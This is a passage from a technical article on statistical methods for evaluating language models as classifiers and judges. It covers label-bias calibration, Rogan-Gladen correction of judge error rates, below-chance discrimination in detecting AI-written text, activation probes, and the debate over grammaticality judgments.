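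Reif and Schwartz average within each true label, and Bhatt and Ivanova use a balanced set. Either method avoids the problem when estimating $b$. But removing $b$ entirely assumes that both labels are equally likely in use. If the doctor in the first section divided out a justified prior about a rare disease, the estimated probability that the patient has it would rise from 5 to 98 percent. An evaluator who knows the base rate $\pi$ where the model will be used should account for it in the threshold by adding $\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ to the corrected log-odds.

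### Three or more labels

With more labels, the correction subtracts a separate constant from each label's log-probability. The log-odds between any two labels still shift by the same amount on every item, so the AUC for each pair of labels doesn't change. But the ranking by the probability of one label against all the others can change. Suppose the estimated preference is 0.40 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.10 for C:

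| | A | B | C | A after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Item 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Item 1 had a higher probability of A than item 2 before the correction but has a lower one afterwards, because most of item 1's remaining probability was on C, which the correction multiplies by ten. The correction can therefore raise or lower an AUC for "A or not A".

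The correction adds no information about the items, because the corrected probabilities are a fixed function of the original ones. If the original probabilities are independent of the true label, the corrected ones are too, and balanced accuracy stays at $1/n$. Balanced accuracy reliably above $1/n$ therefore shows that the model was already discriminating before the correction.

Labels of different lengths cause a more serious problem. If an evaluator multiplies the token probabilities, a long label gets a tiny probability on an empty input, and dividing by it can make the classifier choose that label every time. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* illustrates this by adding the opening of a Dickens novel as a sixth label in a sentiment task. Llama 3.1 8B gave this label a probability of about $10^{-14}$ for a glowing product review, but after the "N/A" correction its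 share was 0.99.

The paper's own method, *normalised contextual calibration* (NCC), takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities first and then divides by the same average for empty inputs. In the Dickens example, it gave the correct label, "very positive", 0.81. These are F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt:

| Method | DBpedia, 14 topics | SST-5, sentiment | Mean of 8 datasets |
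|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected product | 83.4 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| Product, corrected with empty inputs | 1.0 | 23.9 | 15.4 |
| Product, corrected with batch mean | 1.0 | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| Geometric mean, corrected with empty inputs (NCC) | 92.5 | 38.2 | 63.5 |
| Geometric mean, corrected with batch mean | 92.0 | 49.5 | 65.9 |

On a balanced test with $n$ labels, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of $2/(n(n+1))$, which is 1.0 percent for 14 labels. The two corrections that scored 1.0 percent on DBpedia, which has 14 labels, had apparently turned a good classifier into one of this kind.

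NCC lowered the score on SST-5, probably because the empty inputs gave a poor estimate of the model's label preference. The paper instead argues that the adjustment was unnecessary because the five examples already showed the model every label. But correcting with the batch mean raised the score by seven points with the same examples, so there was a preference to correct.

NCC's gains also need a different interpretation from those of a fixed shift. NCC takes a geometric mean, which divides each label's log-probability by its number of tokens. If two labels differ in length, this can change the ranking of items even when they are the only labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better measuring how well a label fits, rather than from removing a constant preference.

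### Correcting a total

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how many items have a certain label, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. This doesn't require correcting any single answer. Written with H and F, the formula for the predicted share of "yes" is

$$p = \pi H + (1-\pi)F .$$

Solving for π, the true share, gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p - F}{H - F} .$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimate*, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. On the test where 80 percent of the items are "yes", model A answers "yes" 86 percent of the time. Its H is 0.90 and its F is 0.70, so the estimate is 0.16/0.20, or 80 percent. Model B answers "yes" 56 percent of the time, and its estimate is also 80 percent. For model C, the estimate is 0/0, because a constant responder's answers carry no information about the true share.

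The correction doesn't improve A's individual answers. H and F must be estimated from a separate *calibration set*, for which people have supplied the true labels. The estimate works even if that set has a different base rate, provided H and F are the same in both sets of data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* derives the same formula for language-model judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* adds the condition that H be greater than F.

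The weak point is the denominator, which is Youden's J. If the calibration set puts A's H at 0.86 instead of 0.90, the estimate jumps from 80 to 100 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance, for $n$ judged items and a calibration set with $m_1$ "yes" and $m_0$ "no" items:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \hat\pi^2\,\frac{H(1-H)}{m_1} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}\right].$$

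With 1,000 judged items, 100 calibration items of each kind and a true share of 80 percent, the standard errors are:

| H | F | J | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.90 (model A) | 0.70 | 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.60 (model B) | 0.40 | 0.2 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 44 |

Judging more items hardly helps when J is low, because most of the error comes from the calibration set. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen test items instead, and the evaluator ignored the judge, the standard error would be 2.8 points. For a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often, the paper's formulas imply that correction can beat this simpler use of the same human labels only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for correction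 to do better, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The estimate removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the average error in six models' win rates moved close to zero. The 95 percent intervals contained the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

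### Comparing two models with one judge

A judge's H and F may depend on whose answers it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
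|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same H and F for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate H and F | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The second row follows from the formula. If both models share the same H and F, then F cancels and

$$\hat\pi_{\text{Gemma}} - \hat\pi_{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{p_{\text{Gemma}} - p_{\text{Qwen}}}{J} .$$

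When J is positive, this correction magnifies the raw difference and cannot reverse its sign. Dividing −12.7 by −33.0 gives 0.38, which is the judge's J on Qwen's answers. This suggests that the shared calibration came from those answers.

PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{calibration}}) ,$$

where $\bar Y$ is the true share in the calibration set. The weight λ shrinks towards zero as J does, so a useless judge is simply ignored. PPI++ got the direction right here but overstated the gap. It also needs human labels for each model's answers, and the *How to Correctly Report* paper shows that a simpler version, with λ fixed at 1, becomes biased when the calibration and test sets have different base rates. Fiedler recommends reporting H, F and J with confidence intervals, separately for each model,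 before relying on any corrected comparison.

### Rare labels and silent judges

When a label is rare, the corrected estimate can be very uncertain even if J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* used a language-model judge to estimate how often pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. If such a judge called 5 percent of all pairs similar, the corrected estimate would be about 2 percent. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs tested, the false-positive rate F could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 5 percent. The paper also applied these error rates to pairs of human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption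 that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

*Catching One in Five (2026)* describes a judge that monitored software agents handling customer transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one deployment it reported no defects. F and the Rogan-Gladen estimate are both zero in that case, but defects could still be present. If the judge had a one in five chance of catching each defect, it would report none about 11 percent of the time when checking 100 items of which 10 were defective. The real uncertainty is greater, because one in five refers to kinds of defect, and a judge that never recognises some kinds will miss them however many items it checks.

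## Answers below chance, and knowledge the answers do not show

If a model ranks the items backwards, giving the "no" items higher log-odds of "yes" than the "yes" items, label calibration can't correct the ranking and a label preference can't have caused it, because neither changes the order of the items.

A J or d' below 0, or an AUC below 0.5, is a sign of a reversed ranking if it is lower than luck would explain. Low accuracy alone is not, since a model that always gives the rarer label also scores low. A model with an AUC of 0.2 separates the two labels as well as one with an AUC of 0.8, but ranks them in the wrong order. GPT-4o probably had a reversed ranking when it matched all three exam answers to the wrong writers far more often than expected by chance.

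### Written by a person or by an AI

In pilot work, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages were written by a human or an AI. Students had written some of the messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the rest. With each of five prompts, every model labeled at most 16 percent of the AI messages as AI. All four models preferred the answer "human", but their confidence ratings differed in how well they separated the AI messages from the human ones. The ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could distinguish the messages fairly well and mainly needed a different threshold. The ratings of GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, and no threshold would have helped.

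The main study used six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock scored each text by the log-odds of "KI" (AI) against "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. A positive d' means that AI texts tended to get the higher log-odds of "AI". These are the values before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

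| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

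In 23 of these 36 conditions, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, but the log-odds show that many models ranked the texts backwards. At the lowest d' in the table, −1.01, a random AI text had higher log-odds of "AI" than a random human text only 24 percent of the time. When the post-trained Qwen3 received the question in its usual chat format, its d' on the newspaper texts fell to −1.30, which lowers that figure to 18 percent.

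Many of the smaller negative values could be due to chance, and the newspaper segments come from only 14 articles. But Gemma 3 and Qwen3 also scored below chance on the chats under two other wordings of the prompt. Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average drop was fairly consistent across prompts, but the individual results were not, and d' fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text collection.

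### Reading the internal states

The texts did contain the information the models needed. Laubrock showed this with *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A typical probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{AI} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + w_0)}} .$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and at the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $w_0$ to texts with known true labels, then tests the probe on other texts. The language model doesn't change. Laubrock put all the texts derived from one human original in the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic.

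| Median d' or range | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on activations | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Post-trained models' answers, plain prompt | −0.81 to +0.28 | −1.01 to +0.07 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The highest possible d' on the textbook collection is 3.73, so the probes there made almost no mistakes. When the true labels were shuffled, they performed at chance.

A probe's success at the last position shows that information about the words of a text is still there, but not that the model has combined it into a judgment about authorship that its answers leave out. A classifier that only counted words, with no language model involved, reached a d' of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. A probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, reached a d' of 1.48 on the chats. A language model has to carry information about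 the words through its layers, and a probe with thousands of activations to choose from can build a word-based rule out of them.

The probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns from labelled texts what AI writing looks like in that collection. This matters because what distinguishes AI writing varies between collections, and no single property held across both the newspaper texts and the chats. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper texts to the chats, they ranked the chats backwards, with a median d' of about −0.46 for the Gemma models.

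### Learning which features go with which label

Solved examples in the prompt give the model some of the help that the probe gets. Two examples hardly helped, but with 16, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. On the chats, d' rose from −0.68 to +0.15 for the Qwen3 base model and from −0.80 to −0.17 for its post-trained version.

Examples, unlike calibration, can change how a model ranks the items. The improvement suggests that the models could detect some of the relevant differences but had linked them to the wrong labels. That explains only part of the failure, because the post-trained model was still behind its base model after 16 examples in all five comparisons.

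In the chats, most of the post-trained models tested treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. But the students in this collection used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suspects the models relied on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal, which no longer fits models told to sound like a group chat. The evidence is correlational, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit this explanation, because after fine-tuning it weighted these features the other way. It was also the only post-trained model above chance on the chats.

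A training experiment produced the same kind of reversal on purpose. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of whether a German news article came from a person or an AI. In one version the labels were correct, and in another they were random:

| Test texts | d' after correct labels | d' after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | 4.28 | 0.13 |
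| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correctly labeled news made the model worse than chance on chats. Its log-odds on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe from the original base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had apparently learned to use the features that distinguish AI from human news, some of which indicate the opposite in chats. A d' below zero can therefore come from a rule that works well on other texts. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary post-training lowers d' for the same reason, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

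Laubrock copied activations between the base version of Apertus and its version after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to find where post-training had changed the judgment. On the textbook summaries, the base version had a d' of +0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. Halfway through the network, replacing the fine-tuned version's activations for the text with the base version's left d' near zero, at −0.11. Replacing its activations for the question and answer cue instead raised d' to +0.41. By that depth, the change was in what the model had drawn from the text, not in how it represented the text. In earlier layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the difference.

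### What a stated base rate changes

Telling the models what share of the texts came from an AI shifted the log-odds too little in the base models and too much in most of the post-trained ones, and it did not correct the ranking. When the stated share rose from 20 to 80 percent, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could hardly move. The change in d' averaged only 0.14 and had no consistent direction.

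In the base models, the sentence shifted the log-odds by a similar amount for every text (standard deviation 0.08 to 0.33), almost as a change in the constant $b$ would. In some post-trained models the shift varied much more, with a standard deviation of up to 3.14. Adding a base rate should shift every text equally, so these models were doing something else with the sentence, perhaps using it as a hint about the expected answer. Relative to the spread of the log-odds among texts of the same class, the stated share moved the base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. The two groups differ much less on this measure than in their raw shifts.

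### "The city of Bokaro is not in China"

Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgment. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements about cities were true, using 748 matched pairs of true and false statements. Probes on all six base models reached the maximum d' of 4.54.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
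| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

This is a better example of knowledge that the answers don't show than authorship is. Counting words can hardly explain the probes' success, because the words in a statement don't reveal which country a city is in. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less certain, since these models gave only about a fifth of their probability to "True" and "False" together.

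The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 both answered "False" almost every time, so their confusion matrices would look nearly the same. Under the standard signal detection model, calibrating both models to a neutral threshold would give OLMo 2 an accuracy of about 66 percent and Apertus about 33 percent. This would show that OLMo 2 has some ability to discriminate and that Apertus ranks true and false items in reverse.

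The reversal may come from ignoring the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. It ranked them backwards in both base models, with a d' of −1.43 for Apertus and −1.28 for OLMo 2. The probe seems to have detected whether the city and country match, but in a true negated statement they don't. If the models' answers relied on the same signal, they would be backwards too. Laubrock didn't check whether the answers followed this signal statement by statement, and OLMo 2's answers were above chance.

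The training data may explain why post-training helped here but hurt on authorship. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true or false, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus. A keyword search of the same data found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only two sets of training data and the search could miss unusual phrasings.

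### The dispute over grammar judgments

Linguists have argued over a similar gap between what models answer and what they have learned. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, all now very old, whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times. In the table, the last three columns follow from the first two:

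| Model | Accuracy | Answered "yes" | Grammatical sentences right | Ungrammatical sentences right | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% | 0.47 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% | 0.45 |

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models favour "yes" and are insensitive to grammatical errors. They argue that someone who has learned a rule applies it consistently, as their 80 human participants mostly did. The models often changed their answer to the same sentence, and no model was right significantly more than half the time on ungrammatical sentences.

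The lean toward "yes" is clear, but all three models accepted ungrammatical sentences less often than grammatical ones, so the figures don't support complete insensitivity to grammaticality. The discrimination was weak. Even at a neutral threshold, davinci3's d' would give an accuracy of only about 63 percent.

The changing answers are also ambiguous. If a model samples "yes" with probability $p$ each time, two successive answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The models' answers changed about 22 percent of the time. A model that gives one answer with a steady probability of 87 percent would change its answers at that rate, and it would be unsure rather than answering at random.

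Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, because a model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. Many fluent speakers, similarly, can't state the rules they follow. Hu and colleagues instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical point being tested, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical version a higher probability. Results were at or near 100 percent for every construction except sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored below half.

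They also questioned the answer key. For example, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. They then repeated the original question with the instructions that people had seen, which asked for "C" if the sentence was correct and "N" if not. The lean towards acceptance disappeared in every model but davinci2, so much of it probably came from the word "yes" or from the open answer format. The two davinci models were still close to chance, so the lean had not masked much discrimination in their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, did better than the human participants.

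In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with a counterpart. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found was right only 60 percent of the time for davinci2 and 58 percent for davinci3. They also found that the other team had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct reply because it ended in "C". They did not say how many such replies there were, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the results.

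### Why pairs and single sentences disagree

A comparison within a pair is a forced choice, so it removes both the threshold and any preference for "yes". It tests whether breaking a rule lowers a sentence's probability when almost everything else stays the same. A single threshold tests whether probability can sort unrelated sentences, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why it usually can't. They write the probability of a sentence $s$ as

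$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is the message and $g$ is whether the writer expresses it grammatically. Suppose writers make an error with a small probability $\epsilon$, and there are $K$ equally likely errors. A grammatical sentence then has a probability of about $P(m)(1-\epsilon)$, and a version $s'$ with one error has about $P(m)(1-\epsilon)\,\epsilon/K$. The message cancels when we compare them:

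$$\ln P(s) - \ln P(s') \approx \ln\frac{K}{\epsilon} .$$

If the two sentences have different messages, the difference also includes $\ln P(m_1) - \ln P(m_2)$, which can easily be larger than the effect of an error. With $K = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an error makes a sentence 10,000 times less likely, but one message can be millions of times less likely than another. GPT-2, an old model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon much more often than about several. Using 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, the team confirmed that probability is a poor way to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they are unpaired.

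Failing the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned grammar. But Leivada and colleagues are right that success on pairs doesn't show that a model can judge a sentence on its own. Newer models answer the direct question more reliably. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4 changed its answers less often than ChatGPT-3.5 or Google's Bard, although all three changed their answers more often on ungrammatical sentences.

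Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a better signal in the activations of six base models. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences, made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained probes to tell the originals from the copies. They then tested the probes on sentences from grammar benchmarks, including some in languages the probes had never seen. These are two of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

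| Score | Dutch pairs | Dutch single sentences (AUC) | Chinese pairs | Chinese single sentences (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 86% | 0.63 | 62% | 0.58 |
| Probe trained on English | 84% | 0.73 | 75% | 0.67 |

The Dutch results for sentence probability reproduce the dispute with one model and one set of sentences. The grammatical version has the higher probability in 86 percent of pairs, but the AUC is only 0.63 when any grammatical sentence is compared with any ungrammatical one. The probe does better on single sentences, with an AUC of 0.73, but that is still far from reliable.

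The probe was also worse than sentence probability at telling plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, so it wasn't simply detecting odd content. Word counts are a less likely explanation here than for the German texts, because shuffling a sentence doesn't change its words and a probe trained on English can't rely on Dutch or Chinese vocabulary. The base models' activations therefore contain information about grammar that sentence probability partly hides. A probe can't show whether a model uses this information when asked about a sentence.
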